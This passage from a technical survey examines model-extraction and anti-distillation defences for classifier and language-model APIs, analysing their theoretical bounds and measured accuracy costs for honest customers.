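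A cruder limit needs no information about the new inputs. Suppose a share s of the traffic is unlike anything in the validation set, and the rest resembles it. Even if the defence changed every label in the unfamiliar part, the share of changed labels would be at most (1 − s) times the validation figure, plus s. With a validation figure of 1% and s = 5%, the limit is 5.95%, and the unfamiliar part contributes 5 percentage points of that. The provider seldom knows s in advance. It can detect a shift by comparing clean and served labels on live traffic, but only after customers have received the changed labels.

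Defences that leave the predicted label unchanged on every query, such as ADS-C and ModelGuard-S, avoid this problem. They also have no sampling error, because they don't rely on estimates from a sample.

Other bounds survive in part. A label whose probability margin exceeds the ℓ1 budget cannot change, whatever the input, and the survival formula for Gaussian noise still gives the right probability for each set of logits. But the share of inputs with narrow margins changes with the traffic, so a noise level chosen from the old median margin may miss its accuracy target. The accuracy corridor also remains true on new traffic, but the provider has to recompute both ends from the new inputs.

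### MISLEADER: training a new model to serve

*MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider train new models to answer queries in place of the clean one. Limits on perturbation size don't help here, because a model with new weights could change the label of any input.

Each new model learns from two goals at once. It should match the clean model and the true labels on the training images, and a simulated surrogate should find it hard to imitate. The objective, which training makes as small as possible, is

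average loss against the clean model − λ · average loss of the surrogate against the new model.

During training, the provider alternates between improving the surrogate and adjusting the new model. The surrogate's inputs are cropped, tilted and recoloured training images, which stand in for an attacker's queries. Cheng and colleagues train three networks of different designs this way, and the API returns the average of their probabilities.

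Their first theorem limits the gap between this objective on n training inputs and its value on the whole distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

2B · ℜ + B · √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

where B is the largest possible loss and ℜ is the Rademacher complexity. That number measures how well the models could fit random noise. The theorem assumes that the inputs are independent and that attackers and customers draw from the same distribution.

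The bound covers the difference between the customers' loss and the surrogate's, so it doesn't limit the accuracy that customers lose. The difference can be small because the surrogate does badly, even when customers are also worse off. Setting λ to zero would isolate the customers' part, but Cheng and colleagues don't calculate ℜ for their networks. If the networks are flexible enough to fit any pattern on the training images, ℜ is about ½ and the first term alone equals B, so the bound allows any loss.

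The provider would still have to turn even a good bound on the loss into a bound on labels. The argument that does this for squared error works here too. If the loss is the KL divergence, Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to ℓ1 distance, gives for any γ

share of changed labels ≤ 2 · (average KL) / γ² + share of inputs with margin at most γ.

With an average KL of 0.01 and γ = 0.5, the first term is 8%, so a small average divergence still allows many labels to change.

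The second theorem limits the gap between a surrogate's loss on customers' inputs and its loss on the synthetic queries that trained it. The gap is at most 2ρL · W₁, where ρ and L limit how fast the loss and the models' outputs can change, and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance inputs must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Cheng and colleagues argue that a larger W₁ makes copying harder. The theorem doesn't establish this, because the actual gap can stay small even when its upper limit rises.

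The same argument could bound harm to customers under distribution shift. The proof requires only two models whose outputs change at a limited rate, so they could be the served model and the clean one. W₁ would then measure how far customers' inputs had moved from the validation inputs. The provider would still need a value of L small enough to give a useful bound, and the values that can be proved for deep networks are often too large.

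The evidence on customers' accuracy therefore comes from measurement. With the defence, mean accuracy over five runs rose from 94.9% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.7% to 78.2% on CIFAR-100, and stayed at 98.9% on MNIST. The CIFAR-100 gain is about the size of the variation between runs of the clean model, which was 1.25 points. The defence also averages three networks, which usually beats a single network like the clean model. The accuracy lost to the defensive training itself would be the gap between the defence and an ordinary ensemble of the same three designs.

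Accuracy can rise even when many labels change. The CIFAR-10 figures are consistent with between 0.55% and 9.6% of labels changing, and the CIFAR-100 figures with between 1.4% and 45%. Customers who built software around the clean model can therefore expect some of its behaviour to change.

The defence reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a surrogate trained on real images from 85.4% to 54.9%. An attacker who used synthetic images and only the returned labels still reached 71.0%, compared with 84.7% against the undefended model.

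### Perturbing only suspicious traffic

Many providers would prefer to leave most customers alone and perturb only the accounts or queries that a detector flags. The average cost to honest customers is then

false-positive rate × accuracy drop on flagged honest traffic.

If the detector wrongly flags 2% of honest traffic, and the defence cuts accuracy on that traffic from 80% to 60%, honest customers lose 0.4 percentage points on average, but each wrongly flagged customer loses 20.

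The average accuracy drop is at most the false-positive rate times clean accuracy, or 1.6 points in this example, because a defence can't take away more correct answers than the clean model gives. This limit holds whatever the perturbation does to the outputs, but it depends on the false-positive rate for current customers, which can drift just as margins do.

The accuracy drop has to be measured on flagged honest traffic, because a detector that looks for unusual inputs will also flag honest customers who send them. The clean model may be less accurate on these inputs, and its margins may be narrower, so a drop measured on an ordinary test set can be too high or too low.

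Even a good detector flags mostly honest accounts when thieves are rare. Among 100,000 accounts with ten thieves, a 2% false-positive rate flags about 2,000 honest accounts and at most ten thieves. Wang and colleagues argue that a provider can flag accounts more readily when the penalty is noise instead of a ban. In the example, a ban removes all 80 points and noise removes 20, so four times as many false alarms would cause the same average loss, but they would affect four times as many people.

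The harm may fall more heavily on some groups. Suppose a tenth of customers work in a second language, and the detector flags 11% of them but only 1% of everyone else. The overall rate is still 2% and the average loss is 0.4 points, but the second-language customers lose 2.2 points on average and the others lose 0.2.

Wang and colleagues ask providers to audit detectors for such disparities and to keep this kind of defence out of safety-critical services. They also note that customers who read the full scores notice the noise at much milder settings than those who read only the label, and so have a greater need for a way to appeal. The harm lasts until the provider removes the flag, so the time taken to review an appeal adds to it.

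### Adaptive Misinformation and QUEEN

When the clean model's top probability for a query is below a threshold, Adaptive Misinformation mixes a misleading answer into the API's response. This reduced accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points in the tests by Tang and colleagues. Some answers changed by the maximum ℓ1 distance of 2.0, so a customer whose query triggers the defence can receive entirely different scores.

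*QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested the same defence on the same datasets and network designs, and found accuracy drops of 1.7 to 2.6 points. Its lower threshold on CIFAR-10 (0.3, against 0.7 in Tang and colleagues' test) should have affected fewer honest images, yet the drop was twice as large. The difference must therefore come from the trained networks or other details of the set-up. The accuracy loss measured for one model is thus weak evidence about the loss for another, even with the same design and training data.

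QUEEN also tracks how much of each class a user has explored. The provider maps the training images to points in a plane, where images of one class form a cluster. It then draws a circle around the centre of each cluster, with a radius equal to the average distance of that class's images from the centre. Each new query that lands in the circle covers a small disc, larger near the centre. Once a user's discs cover more than a set share of the circle, 20% in the main tests, the API answers sensitive queries with scores designed to reverse the surrogate's training gradient. Those scores can change the label. The provider also alters the scores for queries outside the circle, but stops before the label changes.

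An honest customer's accuracy loss therefore depends on how many queries that customer has sent. A disc has radius r at most, shrinking from 0.92r at the centre to 0.5r at the edge. If the circle's radius is 20r, the discs reach the 20% limit after between 94 and 320 separate queries per class. Typical images reach the limit fastest because they land near the centre. The clean model also tends to classify these images correctly, so a loyal customer with ordinary photos could lose correct answers.

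The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points.

| Dataset | Adaptive Misinformation, Tang and colleagues | Adaptive Misinformation, Chen and colleagues | QUEEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| CUB200 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

No theorem limits any of these drops. Chen and colleagues prove a result linking QUEEN's threshold to the error of an attacker's copy, but it doesn't cover customers. It also relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the gap between a model's true error and its error on the training answers. With fewer honest answers, that limit becomes looser, but the copy need not be worse.

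QUEEN lowered the best surrogate's accuracy by 3.2 to 11.1 points. An API that returned only labels lowered it by 2.2 to 7.5 points without losing any accuracy itself, so in exchange for its loss of accuracy, QUEEN lowered the surrogate's accuracy by a further 1.0 to 6.3 points, depending on the dataset.

### A harmlessness theorem and its detector

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) proves a theorem about false alarms for a defence that protects language-model APIs. The provider gives every query a suspicion score. Once the score exceeds 0.6, the API's normal answer includes an extra sentence about a true but useless topic, such as an obsolete medical theory. The provider hopes an automated attacker will waste its remaining queries following these leads.

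Their theorem states that an honest query sets off the trap with probability at most

exp(−2W(τ − μ₀)² / λ²),

where τ is the threshold, W is the number of recent queries considered and λ is here the range of each term in the score. The key assumption is that honest queries have an average similarity of at most μ₀ to every trap topic, with μ₀ below τ. Dai and Dong put the bound at about 1.1% for τ = 0.6.

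In the proof, μ₀ limits the average suspicion score, but that score doesn't measure similarity to trap topics. It starts at 0.20. A question of at least eight tokens (words or pieces of words) adds 0.15, and a word such as "define", "explain" or "which" adds another 0.15. Each query in the session adds 0.0014, up to 0.35. Honest customers could satisfy the assumption and still get high scores by asking many long questions.

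The score's formula gives a better guarantee than the theorem does, with no assumption about what customers ask.

| Type of question | First query in a session that can set off the trap |
|---|---|
| Long, with one of the listed words | 72nd |
| Long, or with one of the listed words | 179th |
| Neither | never |

A session of 71 queries or fewer can therefore never set off the trap. None of 8,242 benchmark questions set it off, and neither did any of 500 simulated sessions of 50 queries, but the highest possible scores in those tests were too low to do so. They were about 0.50 for the benchmark questions, if those were scored one at a time, and 0.57 for the sessions. A more informative test simulated a student who asked 100 quick questions before an exam. Dai and Dong report no false alarms there either, which by the formula means that none of the last 29 questions was both long and worded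 in one of the listed ways.

Their results for attackers don't fit the formula. They report that the detector caught the simulated attacker at the fifth query and that the attacker's average score was 0.86. The formula limits the score to 0.51 at the fifth query and to 0.85 at any point. The detector they ran must have differed from the formula, so the table above may not describe its false alarms.

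A false alarm does little damage in this design, however likely it is. The customer still gets the normal answer, followed by an irrelevant sentence that is a nuisance, and perhaps confusing in a medical setting.

Attackers can avoid the detector by splitting their queries into short sessions. When 500 queries were spread over 20 sessions and worded to avoid suspicion, the defence lowered the surrogate's agreement with the model by 1.1 points instead of 5.6. Dai and Dong suggest adding up suspicion across an account's sessions. With the printed formula, an honest customer would then eventually reach 179 queries, and every long question after that would set off the trap. The provider would have to let old queries expire or raise the threshold, and either change would also help a patient attacker.

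### Fresh noise and fixed noise

Drawing new noise for every query and deriving the noise from the input change the same share of labels on average over many different inputs, but they distribute the errors differently among individual customers.

Suppose the noise changes a photo's label with probability 8%. If the defence draws fresh noise for each query, a customer who submits the photo five times and takes the most common answer will see three or more wrong labels only about 0.5% of the time. If the noise is fixed for each photo, 8% of customers with such photos get a wrong label, and resubmitting the photo returns the same label.

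Fresh and fixed noise differ most for customers who send the same inputs repeatedly. Suppose noise changes 1% of labels and a company sends 1,000 queries, made up of ten documents submitted 100 times each. Fresh noise causes about ten errors. Fixed noise has a 90% chance of causing none, and otherwise causes at least 100. The expected number is the same, but a guarantee about the average is of very little use to this company because, under fixed noise, its queries amount to only ten independent samples. However, fixed noise lets the provider compute the served label for a known, frequent input in advance and correct it if the noise has changed it.

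If a defence adds fresh noise to each answer, both customers and attackers can recover accuracy by repeating queries. When Wang and colleagues tested an API that returned only labels, a majority vote over 64 repeats of each query raised accuracy from 47.3% to 63.1%, close to the clean model's 64.0% in their main test. An honest customer would have to pay for all 64 queries to get one such answer. A surrogate trained on the same votes improved from 44.9% to 56.0%.

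Fixed noise prevents this for exact repeats, but a slightly cropped photo gets new noise. An honest customer may therefore get a better answer by retaking a picture, but may also get different labels for two nearly identical pictures. If the provider derives the noise from the account as well as the input, an attacker with several accounts can average across them, and two customers who submit the same document may get different labels.

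Consistent answers matter even for defences that never change a label. Tang and colleagues tested a variant of ModelGuard-S that returned the nearest stored vector, which sometimes changed as the list of vectors grew. When an attacker sent the same 50,000 queries twice, between 393 and 2,443 answers differed, depending on the dataset. Averaging each differing pair brought the scores 31 to 46% closer to the clean ones. ModelGuard-S itself avoids this by returning the first stored vector that fits instead of the nearest. This does not reduce accuracy for customers.

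## Do the guarantees carry over to models that write free text?

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The API usually picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each step is a classification, like the photo example but with tens of thousands of classes. Caliber's multiple-choice tests used a single step per question, so the classifier formulas applied to them directly.

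A full answer has no single top-1 label. Many different texts can answer a question correctly, and a clean model that draws tokens at random rarely writes the same long text twice, so counting changed texts is a poor measure of accuracy. A changed token also alters the input to every later step. Evaluators therefore score the whole answer, for example by comparing the final number in a maths solution with the known result. Zhou and colleagues also judge a service by its complete texts, and require that for every prompt the distribution of served texts lies within a fixed distance of that of the model the customer paid for. Customers also pay by the token, so a defence that lengthens answers costs them more even if every answer stays correct.

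### Two guarantees that survive

Some APIs let customers choose greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token. A defence that never changes the top token then never changes the text, because each step starts from the same input as it would without the defence. ADS-C's guarantee would carry over in this way, but an attacker who reads only the text would also get the clean text, so the defence could protect only the reported probabilities.

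Random sampling breaks this guarantee. Suppose the clean model gives the right next token a probability of 0.99. When ADS-C's cap takes effect, it can reduce that probability to 0.513 or less. The right token would still rank first, but a random draw would miss it at least 48.7% of the time instead of 1%.

A provider can also leave the answer unchanged and add text after it. Dai and Dong's honeypot defence does this, except when a question matches a trap topic, in which case the API returns a stored answer. The extra sentence can't change the answer before it, though it could cause errors in software that reads the result from the last line.

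### What a limit on each token guarantees

Suppose a defence changes the token probabilities only slightly, so that at every step, whatever the text so far, the total variation distance (half the ℓ1 distance) between the original and perturbed distributions is at most δ.

Imagine the clean and served models writing side by side. Their distributions for the first token overlap in at least 1 − δ of the probability. We can therefore link the two random draws so that each model keeps its own distribution and both pick the same token with probability at least 1 − δ. Probabilists call this a coupling. If the first tokens match, both models face the same text at the second step, and the argument repeats. After T tokens,

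chance that the whole answers coincide ≥ (1 − δ)ᵀ.

Identical answers get identical scores, so

accuracy drop ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ ≤ Tδ.

| Answer length (tokens) | Largest drop at δ = 0.001 (points) | δ that guarantees a drop of at most 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 63.2 | 0.00001 |
| 10,000 | almost 100 | 0.000001 |

At δ = 0.001, a customer would hardly notice the change to any one token, yet over 1,000 tokens the bound allows accuracy to drop by up to 63 points. Nobody can tighten the bound using δ alone, because if the defence moved a probability of 0.001 at each step onto a token that ruined the answer, a model that had always been right would be right only 36.8% of the time. Real answers tolerate more changes than the bound assumes. The coupling argument counts writing "so" instead of "therefore" as a failure, although that change rarely spoils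 a solution.

A limit on KL divergence gives a better result when the defence moves probability only between plausible tokens. The KL divergence between whole answers is the sum of the average divergences at each step, and Pinsker's inequality then gives

accuracy drop ≤ √(KL divergence of the whole answer / 2).

The divergence here is measured from the served distribution to the clean one. If the defence shifts 0.001 of probability between two tokens that each had 50%, the divergence is about 0.000002 per step and 0.002 over 1,000 tokens, which limits the drop to 3.2 points instead of 63. If the defence moves the same 0.001 to a token with a clean probability of one in a billion, the divergence is about 0.013 per step, and the bound over 1,000 tokens exceeds 100 points.

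In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) limit this same quantity, averaged over prompts, and derive the best defence for a given limit. That defence makes each answer less likely by a factor that grows exponentially with its value to a copier. By Pinsker's inequality, guaranteeing an accuracy drop of at most one point would take a limit of 0.0002 for the entire answer, which leaves very little room to mislead a copier.

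### Antidistillation sampling for text

Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on a larger model's outputs, and in language-model papers the term covers what classifier papers call model extraction. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the defence that Ullah and Khojasteh later adapted to classifiers. The penalty works in much the same way as in the classifier version, but the API applies it each time it generates a token, favouring tokens that would make the proxy student worse at a chosen task. In the paper's tests, the two extra proxy runs per token roughly doubled the computation.

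Savani and colleagues want the served tokens to stay probable under the clean model, but they set no limit on the distance from the clean model and prove no bound on the accuracy drop. Their evidence is empirical and comes from a served model with 7 billion parameters and a proxy and a student with about 3 billion each. The proxy and the student came from different model families.

On MMLU, with written reasoning before each answer, the served model scored 72% and a student trained on its clean answers scored 52%. A setting that lowered the served model's accuracy by 4 points cut the student's to 40%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the served model fell from 90% to 89% and the student from 65% to 56%. For each point the served model lost, the student therefore lost 3 points on MMLU and 9 on GSM8K. In the classifier version, the student always lost less than one point for each point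 the served model lost, unless a cap protected the labels. Making the served model's sampling more random lowered its accuracy by the same amount but did not lower the student's.

The rate of 9 is unreliable because it comes from dividing by a single percentage point. On about 1,300 questions, the standard error of a 90% score is roughly 0.8 points, and Savani and colleagues read their figures from smoothed curves. The rate is lower at stronger settings. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that the student loses about 40% on GSM8K when the served model loses 20%.

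These measurements also assume a student that trains on every answer equally. Allouah and colleagues tested students that give more weight to the answers that help them most, which lets them ignore the damaged ones. Against the strongest defences, such students were about 50% more accurate than ordinary ones. *DistillGuard* (2026) compared several kinds of defence that alter outputs and found them generally insufficient to prevent distillation.

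### What the accuracy score leaves out

Savani and colleagues scored each answer by adding a heading for the final answer after the model's reasoning, then letting the model write up to 32 more tokens. A correct result counted as a success, however the reasoning had gone. Their sample answers show how much this can miss:

- At 82.0% served accuracy, the reasoning was readable, but near the end it called the girl in the problem "Stingy Betty".
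- At 70.8%, the answer opened with unrelated words and an apology for not being able to help with sales calculations, then solved the problem correctly.
- At 28.4%, long stretches of word fragments and Chinese characters led to the right number.

A customer who reads the reasoning, or pays for it by the token, loses something in all three cases, even though all three answers are scored as correct. Very random draws also produce garbled text, so the penalty isn't the only possible cause of the damage. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the same defence switched languages when replying to English questions, and argues that evaluators need to test fluency as well as accuracy. In a talk about the method, also titled *Antidistillation Sampling*, co-author Zico Kolter called it "not a practical approach yet".

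### A bound on information

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, defend services that return scores for every token. The API multiplies the clean logits Z by a trained matrix M and uses the result, MZ, both to choose the next token and as the scores it returns. They measure what the scores give away by I(X; Z | Y), the information that the logits carry about the text so far, X, beyond the correct next token, Y. Their Theorem 2 states that for every matrix M,

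I(X; MZ | Y) ≤ I(X; Z | Y).

The theorem sets no limit on the accuracy drop, since it is satisfied even by a matrix of zeros, which would make all tokens equally likely. It doesn't guarantee protection either, because the two sides of its inequality are equal whenever M can be inverted. Fang and colleagues use the identity matrix plus a small correction of rank 32, and a matrix of that form is invertible except in special cases. Their defence therefore probably removes no information, though it can still make the scores harder for a student to learn from.

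To keep answers accurate, they train the matrix to give the correct next token a high probability. A second part of the training objective turns a surrogate student's training gradient away from its clean direction. When they dropped the first part, the served model's accuracy collapsed. They acknowledge having no proof that connects the gradient objective to the information in their theorem.

On 500 problems from the competition-maths benchmark MATH, the accuracy of the served model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 53.8% to 50.4%, a loss of 17 problems. Three smaller students, each trained with four distillation methods, lost an average of 5.6 points, an exchange rate of about 1.6 student points for each point the served model lost. Students trained on written solutions alone beat every student trained on the defended scores, so an attacker could do better by ignoring the scores.

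| Student accuracy on MATH (%) | 3B student | 1.5B student | 0.5B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method, clean scores | 52.6 | 34.4 | 25.8 |
| Best method, defended scores | 46.6 | 29.6 | 19.8 |
| Written solutions only | 49.4 | 31.8 | 20.8 |

An attacker who switches to written solutions loses 3.6 points on average, about as much as the service does.

All these tests used greedy decoding, so any change in the text means the matrix changed a top token. In one example, the model had to work out how many birds sit in six trees. The clean model multiplied the birds per tree by the number of trees, and the defended model listed the trees one by one. Both reached 32, but the coupling argument would count the second text as a failure.

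### Watermarks that preserve the distribution

A computer draws a random token by applying a fixed calculation to a random number. To choose between two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, it can draw a number between 0 and 1 and take the first token if the number is below 0.6. A distribution-preserving watermark replaces the random number with one computed from a secret key and the preceding tokens. To anyone without the key, the choices look random. The provider can later recompute the numbers and check whether a suspicious text matches them more closely than chance would explain.

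Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, note that watermarks help a provider to trace copying but do not prevent it, and that most schemes do change the output distribution. For a scheme that preserves it, the accuracy guarantee is exact. For any prompt and any way of scoring a single answer,

expected score, averaged over all keys = expected score of the clean model.

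The expected accuracy drop is therefore zero, provided the numbers used within one answer are independent of each other. If the provider computes each number from, for example, the last four tokens, a repeated phrase produces the same number again, and the distribution of the whole answer shifts. The provider can avoid this by drawing a fresh random number whenever a phrase repeats.

The guarantee is an average over keys, but a provider normally uses one key for a long time. Once the key is fixed, it and the text so far determine every next token. The total variation distance from the clean distribution can then be close to 1, so the coupling bound allows almost any loss of accuracy. Customers who send many different prompts are still protected from such a loss, because the pseudorandom numbers used to generate different answers behave like independent draws. Accuracy on 2,000 different questions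 then varies around the clean value as it would in an ordinary run.

The equivalence fails when a customer repeats a prompt. If the numbers depend only on the key and the text, the same prompt always produces the same answer. Suppose the clean model solves a certain problem 70% of the time. A customer who asks it five times and takes the most common answer would be right at least 83.7% of the time, and one who can check each answer would find a correct one 99.8% of the time. Under the watermark, the expected accuracy of each answer is still 70%, but all five answers are the same, so both figures fall to 70%.

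### Sharing random numbers between accounts

Diao and colleagues use secret random numbers to hinder copying directly, and their design solves the repeated-prompt problem for anyone with one account. The provider sorts prompts into groups by meaning and counts how many each account has sent in each group. The group and the count determine the random numbers. An account that repeats a prompt gets new numbers each time, so its answers are independent and each follows the clean distribution. But two accounts that each send their first prompt in a group get the same numbers, so an attacker who spreads similar prompts across hundreds of accounts collects answers that resemble each other.

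The test used a large Qwen model as the service. The simulated attacker sent ten versions of each training question, and versions in the same group shared random numbers 70% of the time. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks.

| Student accuracy (%) | Before training | Trained on ordinary answers | Trained on answers with shared numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 |
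| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 |

The students lost between 5 and 13 points, while the expected accuracy for a customer with one account stays the same by construction. Copying was still worthwhile, since every student ended well above its starting point. An attacker who learned how the provider groups prompts could also send all versions of a question through one account and get independent answers, though heavy use of one account is easier to detect.

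Honest customers do face one new risk, because their errors are no longer independent. Suppose 1,000 customers send the same question, each as their first question in its group, and the clean model answers it correctly 90% of the time. Ordinary sampling would give about 100 of them a wrong answer. With shared numbers, all 1,000 get the same answer, so there is a 10% chance that they are all wrong. Diao and colleagues mention a related problem for research groups that run large evaluations from many accounts, and suggest that providers offer these groups access without shared numbers.

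### What providers have said and done

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through fraudulent accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Most of the measures Anthropic listed, such as detecting suspicious patterns, sharing information with other companies and checking new accounts more strictly, don't change the model's outputs. Anthropic also said it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". The statement doesn't explain how these safeguards alter outputs or give a figure for the loss of accuracy.

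According to Allouah and colleagues, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have hidden their models' full reasoning or replaced it with shorter summaries. Summarising the reasoning after the model has finished leaves the final answer unchanged, so accuracy does not fall, but customers who want to check the reasoning lose information. In Allouah and colleagues' experiments, student models trained on such summaries still gained some ability, even when the more useful examples were not given extra weight.

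Researchers have also proposed altering the text only for suspected copiers. When a detector flags a query, the method in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the model's reasoning but aims to keep the answer correct. The harm to honest customers then depends on the detector's false-positive rate, as it does for classifiers.

Customers would struggle to measure for themselves how much accuracy any such safeguard loses. As Zhou and colleagues point out, customers can see what the provider served only through the interface. A customer can run the same benchmark every month, but a lower score could come from a defence, a new model version or a cheaper way of running the old one. The provider can run the benchmark with the defence on and off, and could publish the difference.
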